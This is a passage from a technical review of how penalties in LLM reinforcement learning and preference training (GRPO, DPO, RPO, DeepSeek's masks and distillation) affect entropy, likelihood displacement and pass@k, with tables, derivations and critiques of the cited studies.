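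| Study and model | Before training | GRPO | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.0 | 36.0–37.3 | 42.0–45.3 |
| Huo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.7 | 47.3–50.7 | 48.7–51.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9 | 70.6 | 73.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 77.0 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55.1 | 43.8 | 47.1 |

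GRPO clearly reduced pass@k in two of the five rows, raised it substantially in one, and changed it only slightly in the other two. The large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B may partly reflect a weak starting point, since the untrained 7B model scored below the 1.5B model.

Huo and colleagues suggest that smaller models start with more peaked distributions, which GRPO then sharpens. But GRPO raised four of the five competition scores of another 1.5B model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and lowered none, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO also left average single-attempt accuracy almost unchanged, so better first answers didn't offset the lower pass@128.

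The direct evidence for squeezing in *SPS* is weak. The paper's proof lowers only the penalised token's logit, which raises the probability of every other token by the same factor, but a sign error turns this rise into a fall. The paper reports the average log-probability of each model's greedy answers, where a rise would suggest a more peaked distribution. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, it rose from −124.3 before training to −122.4 after GRPO. On AIME 2025, the figures for GRPO, another algorithm and the proposed method are identical to seven decimal places, probably because of a copying error. The similarity between sampled answers was 88.3 before training and 88.2 after GRPO, so this measure shows no loss of variety.

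*SPS* (Steering Probability Squeezing) alternates reinforcement learning with training on some of the model's own answers, favouring the less likely ones. The paper calls this second stage inverse reinforcement learning, but its loss amounts to ordinary supervised training on the sampled answers. Some of these answers may be wrong, so the stage can raise the probability of text that GRPO has just penalised. SPS had a higher average pass@128 than GRPO in five of the six comparisons. The size of the stage's effect is surprising, because its learning rate was a thousandth of the one used for reinforcement learning.

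### A formula that weakens the push on unlikely tokens

Wang and colleagues argue that rewards suppress alternatives that the model didn't sample, and that penalties then fail to restore them. As an alternative becomes rarer, the model samples it less and has fewer chances to learn that it works. Updates that favour what is already likely are enough to cause this loop, even when the penalties aren't unusually harmful.

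For the effect of a penalty on another token $k$, the paper's main text gives

$$\Delta z_k \propto p_{\text{err}}\, p_k$$

where $p_{\text{err}}$ is the probability of the penalised token. This is the gradient of the token's probability, not of its log-probability, which would leave out $p_{\text{err}}$. If the penalised token has a probability of 0.00001, the formula makes the boost to other tokens 100,000 times smaller. Taken literally, it implies that penalising very unlikely tokens causes almost no squeezing.

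An appendix uses the log-probability version. This version fits GRPO better because dividing by the sampling probability cancels the factor $p_{\text{err}}$ in the first update on a batch. The argument that rare alternatives recover slowly holds for either formula, since both boosts are proportional to $p_k$, but only the log-probability version predicts strong squeezing from unlikely targets.

The paper's motivating measurement also can't show how many valid solutions would be lost by keeping only the model's top-ranked token. Given the beginning of a reference solution, Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranked the reference's next token first 84% of the time and in the top eight 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that keeping only the top token would eliminate about 16% of valid reasoning paths, but a top token that differs from the reference's may begin an equally good step.

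Anchored policy optimization, the proposed remedy, adds an upward push whenever the model makes an error. The push raises the total probability of the eight tokens that were most likely at that position under the original model, excluding the penalised one. If these tokens have a total probability of $P$, the push on the logit of each such token $k$ is proportional to $p_k(1-P)$. A token that has almost vanished therefore still receives very little push. The push also fades if one of the other favoured tokens already dominates, so the method helps most when the dominant token is itself the error.

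Removing the upward push lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@1 from 50.7 to 48.9 and its pass@k from 78.1 to 76.3. On Llama, where GRPO hurt performance most, the method recovered only about 3 of the 11 points lost. A standard penalty for drifting from the original model recovered almost as much. Its pass@k was 47.0, compared with 47.1 for the method, although its pass@1 was 3.5 points lower.

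### Evidence that penalties preserve variety

Zhu and colleagues tested rewards and penalties separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding only its right answers in one run and penalizing only its wrong answers in another. They also tried combining the two, with rewards given one-tenth of their usual weight.

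| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Penalties and weak rewards | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on penalties alone nearly matched GRPO's first-attempt accuracy on MATH without reducing pass@256. Entropy stayed close to the original model's, whereas it fell quickly with rewards alone and gradually with GRPO. The AIME results are less certain because the test has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Wang and colleagues ran their version of the penalty-focused method on the same base model, and its average pass@k was only 0.8 points higher than GRPO's.

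Zhu and colleagues use the same formula as Wang and colleagues, in which penalising a token boosts the alternatives in proportion to their current probability. Zhu and colleagues see this as a benefit because it shifts probability to alternatives that were already relatively likely, while Wang and colleagues see it as a cause of collapse. Both can be right, depending on whether the penalised token is the dominant one or a rare one.

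The large gap between rewards and penalties is puzzling, because the two objectives in the paper have the same gradient when it is calculated exactly. The cause must be something that calculation leaves out, possibly random sampling. Suppose a model solves a question in two equally likely ways, both right. A reward of size 1 for whichever it samples moves the probabilities from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.73 and 0.27, and entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58. Training with penalties alone makes no update, because there is no error. As the model solves more questions, rewards therefore keep shifting probability toward whichever right answers it happens to sample, even after penalties have stopped producing updates on those questions.

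The reverse happens on questions the model always gets wrong, where only the penalty run makes random updates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt, so solved questions may have been more common. This explanation is untested, and the runs also differed in how many samples each update used.

### More variety in tokens but not in solutions

In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) varied the balance between rewards and penalties more gradually. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model and a 32B code model on 25,000 programming problems. In one version of GRPO, they kept the rewards unchanged and divided the penalties by a constant $\delta$, so $\delta = 0.5$ doubled the penalties. Entropy collapsed with weaker penalties and fell more slowly with stronger ones.

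Higher entropy did not lead to more solved problems. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, the 7B model's pass@100 was 52.2 before reinforcement learning, 62.5 after GRPO and 60.5 with doubled penalties. On AIME 2024 and 2025, doubled penalties improved pass@1 but lowered pass@100 by about 2 points compared with GRPO. Across methods, final entropy did not correlate with pass@100. The results support the claim that penalties maintain entropy, but not that they maintain the ability to find solutions.

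Penalties also concentrated the change to the model's output layer in a single direction, which accounted for 78% to 96% of the change in runs that gave failures more weight, compared with roughly 60% in balanced runs. Decugis and colleagues found that the internal states for failed answers varied widely, so most of their effects cancelled, leaving mainly a shared push against tokens that don't belong in code. This resembles the unlearning runs in which damage spread through the output layer, though here the model continued to work.

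Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the experiments. It adds a term $(m_S - m_F)H$ to the predicted change in entropy, where $H$ is the entropy and $m_S$ and $m_F$ are the total weights on successes and failures. If every answer earned the same reward, this term would be positive, but the average update would be zero by the identity above. The term also has the wrong sign for their results, since it implies that extra weight on successes raises entropy.

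Decugis and colleagues propose FADE, a schedule that begins with balanced rewards and penalties and an emphasis on hard problems, then strengthens the penalties once entropy falls below a target. On LiveCodeBench v6, FADE raised the 7B model's pass@100 to 68.2. The 32B model scored 85.3 with FADE and 83.7 with GRPO. Much of the 7B gain came from the emphasis on hard problems, since a version with only that change scored 66.0.

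### Right answers that lose probability

Likelihood displacement can also occur under GRPO. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models to carry out household tasks in a text game or to shop on a simulated website. Entropy fell as the models learnt the required action format. It then repeatedly rose sharply and fell again, while the average log-probability of correct attempts declined. During the rises, the models repeated sentences more often and chose product features that were not on the page.

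The proposed cause is resemblance, as in the theory behind the CHES score. Right and wrong attempts contain many of the same actions and format markers, and the models represented them similarly. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of attempt $i$'s log-probability, and let $c_j$ be the average of $g_i \cdot g_j$ over all $G$ attempts in the group. For very small steps with learning rate $\eta$, the average log-probability of the group changes at the rate

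$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \eta \sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j c_j$$

The average falls if the gradients of the penalised attempts align more strongly with the rest of the group than those of the rewarded attempts do. In a Llama 3.2-3B run, the gradients of the penalised attempts aligned much more strongly just before a rise in entropy than after it.

The falling log-probabilities are weaker evidence. Li and colleagues averaged them over the correct attempts sampled at each stage, so the average covered different attempts each time. Once nearly all attempts were correct, this average was, by definition, almost equal to the negative of the entropy. The fall in log-probability and the rise in entropy are then nearly the same observation, so they can't be treated as cause and effect.

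Their remedy, an added loss that separates the model's representations of right and wrong attempts, provides a better test. Adding it to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the household tasks by 2.8 points and its success rate on the shopping tasks by 3.1 points. In one test with a Llama model, the success rate collapsed to zero with GRPO alone but reached 80% with the added loss. This supports resemblance as a cause of the instability, although a loss that changes the representations could also help in other ways.

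This result differs from squeezing, which lowers entropy, because entropy rose in these agents as probability moved away from the correct attempts and spread out. The probability of correct answers can therefore fall whether the distribution narrows or widens.

### What could reconcile the findings

The probability of the penalised tokens may explain part of the disagreement. If a model's usual answer is wrong, penalties mostly fall on likely tokens and make other answers more likely. As the model improves, more of its errors begin with an unlikely token after text that would normally lead to a right answer, and GRPO gives those rare errors its largest individual penalties. The same method could then preserve variety early in training and reduce it later. According to Huo and colleagues, Tang and colleagues observed in 2025 that penalising unlikely tokens narrowed the distribution and made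 responses less diverse. The studies that compare rewards with penalties don't separate their results by token probability.

The age of the samples could matter as well. Suppose the samples come from an older version of the model with probabilities $\mu$, and training penalises them all equally without correcting for their age. The average logit change is then

$$\sum_y \mu_y\, s\,(p - e_y) = s\,(p - \mu)$$

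Penalties on samples drawn from an older version of the model amplify whatever change is already under way. Outputs that have become more likely since then gain more probability, and those that have become less likely lose more. Equal rewards instead pull the model back towards the older version.

GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. At a single position, this restores the cancellation until clipping disrupts it. Zhu and colleagues made several updates per batch, and Decugis and colleagues sampled and trained on separate machines, so some of their samples were probably slightly stale. Neither study compared fresh samples with old ones. Some developers exclude certain stale penalised samples from training.

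Penalties can also have the opposite effect when right and wrong answers share steps. They should do less damage to right answers in the programming experiments, where failed answers had varied internal states, than in the agent tasks, where right and wrong attempts overlapped. But wrong answers that resemble right ones may also teach more. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites research in which near misses gave a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers, and it trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Discarding every wrong answer that resembles a right one could remove the most useful examples along with the riskiest.

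Some of the conflict comes from treating entropy and pass@k as the same thing. A model can have high entropy because it phrases one solution in many ways, or because it has started to produce nonsense, as the agents did. It can also have low entropy and still solve more problems than before. Stronger penalties fairly consistently slowed the loss of entropy in the mathematics and programming experiments, but the pass@k results are mixed, and many of the differences amount to one or two competition problems.

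No one appears to have run the comparison that would isolate the effect of penalising unlikely tokens in reinforcement learning. Researchers would train two copies of one model on the same fresh samples with the same rewards, penalising only the likely tokens in wrong answers for one copy and only the unlikely tokens for the other. They would scale the updates so that the penalised tokens lose the same total log-probability in both. Repeating this with wrong answers that share many or few steps with right ones would help distinguish the effect of low probability from the effect of resembling a right answer. The researchers would need to measure entropy, pass@k and the log-probabilities of a fixed set of right answers.

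## What developers report from training their own models

Several developers of large models have described problems with negative gradients in their own training runs and the changes they made in response. Their reports show that these problems occur at full scale and were serious enough that developers spent engineering time on them. The reports are weaker evidence about causes, because developers usually change several things at once and seldom publish failed runs.

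### Preferred responses that lost probability

Nvidia observed likelihood displacement in a model over 100 times the size of the largest one Ren and Sutherland tested. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the preferred and rejected responses both consistently lost probability, even when the preferred one was good. Long training also led to overfitting. When the model improved on one test, such as the conversation test MT-Bench, it usually got worse on another, such as the knowledge test MMLU.

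Nvidia added a supervised loss on the preferred responses and used a reward model to select examples whose preferred response was good. It considered this loss especially useful because the preference data didn't come from the reference model. Various intermediate models had written the responses, so the model in training may have assigned many of them low probability, which fits the squeezing account. But Nvidia built some of the harder pairs from several samples of its best model, and those responses may have been very similar.

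*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also added a supervised loss term, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve formatting and keep preferred responses from becoming less likely. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes using a weight of 1 for an 8-billion-parameter model that evaluates other models' answers. Atla applied the term only to preferred responses, to avoid making poor ones more likely.

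The size of these weights is hard to interpret without DPO's constant $\beta$, which scales DPO's push. Nvidia tried supervised weights from 0.00001 to 0.001, at least 200 times smaller than Meta's, but its values of $\beta$ were also small, from 0.0003 to 0.003. DPO's push on the preferred response starts at $\beta/2$, so with $\beta$ at 0.001, Nvidia's largest supervised weight was twice the initial push. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common choice, Meta's weight would be four times the initial push. These ratios assume that both losses sum the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. Averaging the supervised loss over the tokens would make it much weaker.

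A supervised term can stop preferred responses from becoming less likely, whether the cause is squeezing or resemblance. The fact that three developers use one therefore confirms that this drop in likelihood happens, but doesn't help to identify its cause.

### A smaller push against good answers

DPO trains a model to make the gap between the two responses in every pair as wide as possible, even if the dispreferred response is only slightly worse. Nvidia reports that this made the model unlearn good responses unnecessarily. For the next stage, it developed reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which gives each pair its own target gap.

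Let $a$ be the number inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which measures how far the two responses have moved apart, and let $b$ be the difference between their reward-model scores. DPO multiplies its pushes by $1 - \sigma(a)$. Differentiating Nvidia's loss, with its scaling constant at the value of 1 that Nvidia used, gives

$$w_{\text{RPO}} = \sigma(b) - \sigma(a)$$

At the start of training, $a$ is zero and DPO's weight is 0.5. RPO's weight is then 0.05 for a pair whose scores differ by 0.2, and 0.48 for a pair whose scores differ by 4. RPO stops increasing $a$ once it reaches $b$, and decreases $a$ if it exceeds $b$.

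This protects dispreferred responses that are nearly as good as the preferred ones, which many of them probably resemble. But the weight doesn't depend on how likely the dispreferred response is. The loss also constrains only the gap between the two responses, so both can still lose probability together, and Nvidia kept a small supervised term. The table shows the model's scores after each stage of training. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

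| Stage | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 7.99 | 78.3 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO with supervised term | 7.90 | 78.4 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| RPO, first round | 8.21 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| RPO, second round | 8.31 | 78.6 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| RPO, third round | 8.22 | 78.7 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

DPO changed the scores very little, while the first round of RPO improved all of them, IFEval the most. But RPO started from the DPO model and used 300,000 examples instead of 160,000, with a looser quality filter. The table can't show how much of the gain came from the new loss, or how DPO would have performed without the supervised term.

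Two 2026 reports from the section on refusals, on Index SLM and LLM-jp-4, describe changes to the pairs themselves.

### Formatting tokens that occur in both responses

Meta's other change to DPO was to exclude special formatting tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a response, from the loss for both the chosen and the rejected response. When these tokens counted towards the loss, Llama 3 sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta hypothesizes that tokens common to both responses create a conflict, because training tries to make them more and less likely at the same time.

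The one-step calculation suggests when this conflict does harm. The end token follows different text in each response, so the opposing pushes on its probability only partly cancel.

Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.95 after both responses, and the features at the two positions overlap by one-fifth. The upward push after the preferred response and the downward push after the dispreferred one both start at 0.05. After the preferred response, the token's logit changes by 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.05 = +0.04, as intended. Now suppose the end token's probability has fallen to 0.50 after the dispreferred response but is still 0.95 after the preferred one. The downward push has grown to 0.50, so the logit after the preferred response changes by 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.50 = −0.05. Training now makes the model less likely to stop after the preferred response, which could produce the repetition. Abrupt endings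 could arise if the upward push spreads to places where a response should continue.

This case fits resemblance better than squeezing because the problem starts with a token that both responses share. The target's falling probability makes the problem worse. Masking removes both direct pushes, so it can't separate the two effects.

### Discarding penalised samples

In reinforcement learning, some developers keep the rewards but discard some of the penalties. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) is a frequently mentioned case, but the evidence for it is thin. It describes a research agent whose score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through training that mainly used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. An outside summary, ThakiCloud's *Complete Analysis of Moonshot AI Kimi-Researcher*, reports that Moonshot removed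 some negative samples to prevent entropy collapse, but gives neither the rule for choosing them nor a comparison run. The explanation is also disputed, since Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that tokens with positive advantages contribute most to the collapse.

DeepSeek gives an exact rule. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains, the company generates a large batch of answers and divides it into smaller batches for several updates, so the model has already changed by the time it trains on the later ones. The software that generates answers also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. DeepSeek therefore multiplies each answer's part of the GRPO objective by a mask:

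$$M_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_i < 0 \ \text{ and } \ \dfrac{1}{|y_i|}\displaystyle\sum_{t} \log \dfrac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} > \delta \\[2ex] 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $A_i$ is the answer's advantage, $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gives the probabilities reported when the model generated the answer. The rule drops a penalised answer once its tokens have lost too much probability on average. If $\delta$ were 0.1, a typical token would have lost about 10% of its probability by the time the rule dropped the answer, and a 1,000-token answer would be about 10⁴³ times less likely than when the model wrote it. Rewarded answers stay in training however much their probabilities have changed.

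DeepSeek argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while penalised answers that it would no longer write can mislead it or destabilise training. The company says the mask made some otherwise unstable training runs more stable, but gives no figures. It introduced the mask alongside other measures against instability, so it is unclear how much the mask itself helped.

The mask measures how far an answer's probability has fallen since the model wrote it, rather than how low that probability is. An answer that was improbable when the model wrote it, and is still equally improbable, therefore stays in training. NPO's weight has the same limitation in unlearning.

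### Tests of similar masks

*F-TIS* (2026) provides some outside support. It tested a similar filter in a form of GRPO where models learn from one another's answers. The filter left out penalised answers that had drifted beyond a threshold. This stabilised training, which collapsed without the filter.

According to the paper, penalising such answers amplifies improbable tokens and often leads to gibberish. But squeezing would mostly favour likely tokens, so the gibberish may instead come from changes to parameters that many positions share, as in the unlearning runs.

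*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examines which tokens in a drifted answer cause training to collapse. Its experiments relaxed GRPO's clipping so that training could keep lowering a penalised token's probability however far it had already fallen. Very large falls, for instance to less than a ten-thousandth of the token's probability at sampling, were an early sign of collapse. Removing the penalty from those tokens alone did not prevent the collapse, but a mask that covered later tokens in the same answer did.

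GRPO scales each token's update by that token's own probability ratio, so a token whose probability has fallen 10,000-fold receives almost no update. A later token that has kept its probability still receives the full update, even though the model has become at least 10,000 times less likely to write the token before it. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens up to that point.

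DeepSeek's mask is not straightforward evidence for squeezing. GRPO's ordinary clipping already stops the push on a penalised token once that token's own probability has fallen far enough, so the mask mainly removes pushes on the other tokens in the answer. Those tokens may be quite likely given the text before them, even if that text has become very unlikely. The squeezing calculation covers only the target's probability at a single position, so it doesn't predict damage from pushing down likely tokens that follow unlikely text.

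### Keeping rare tokens out of training

DeepSeek also uses top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them to reach a set share of the total probability. In the example with outputs at 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, a share of 95% would leave only the first two, so training could never penalise the others. *DeepSeek-V3.2* justifies such sampling partly as a way to avoid extremely unlikely training targets. This measure matches the squeezing account most closely, because it depends on a token's actual probability and not on how far that probability has fallen.

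Restricting the samples creates another problem, because the remaining probabilities have to be rescaled. The output at 0.90 now has a sampling probability of 0.9375. If training still used 0.90, the ratio of the two would be 0.96 before the model had changed. DeepSeek avoids this by applying the same restriction during training, and reports that the combination helped keep the model's language consistent.

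Tokens that had become very unlikely also disrupted the penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model. With the usual estimate of this penalty, the upward push on a sampled token is $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1$. If the token is 1,000 times less likely under the trained model than under the reference model, the push is 999. DeepSeek reports that such pushes made the updates noisy and lowered the quality of later samples. For a fresh sample, its corrected estimate reduces the push to the logarithm of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which is about 6.9 in this example. Very unlikely tokens can therefore destabilise training through upward pushes as well as downward ones.

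### Distillation in DeepSeek-V4

For its next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still used GRPO to train specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, with settings close to those of earlier work. The account of their training doesn't mention the mask. For the final model, DeepSeek replaced GRPO on mixed tasks with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. The stated purpose is to combine more than ten specialists without the performance loss that often comes with merging their weights or training on mixed tasks, so the change isn't evidence that GRPO's penalties had failed.

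Distillation still lowers the probability of some tokens, but how it does so depends on the estimate. Earlier implementations often used only the token that the student happened to sample, with an advantage of $\log(q_y/p_y)$, where $q_y$ is the specialist's probability for that token and $p_y$ the student's. DeepSeek found that this gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable. It compares the probabilities of the whole vocabulary instead, which changes the logits by

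$$\Delta z_i = s\,p_i\left(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} + D\right), \qquad D = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The factor $p_i$ makes the push very small for unlikely tokens, and every push stops when the student matches the specialist.

Suppose the student has the four probabilities above and the specialist has 0.909, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.001. If the student samples the last output, the older method with $s = 1$ lowers that output's logit by 2.28 and raises the top output's by 2.07, a large squeezing step. The full comparison lowers the last output's logit by 0.023 and raises the top output's by 0.022. The two methods give the same average update over the student's own samples, but the full comparison avoids the occasional large step against a rare token.
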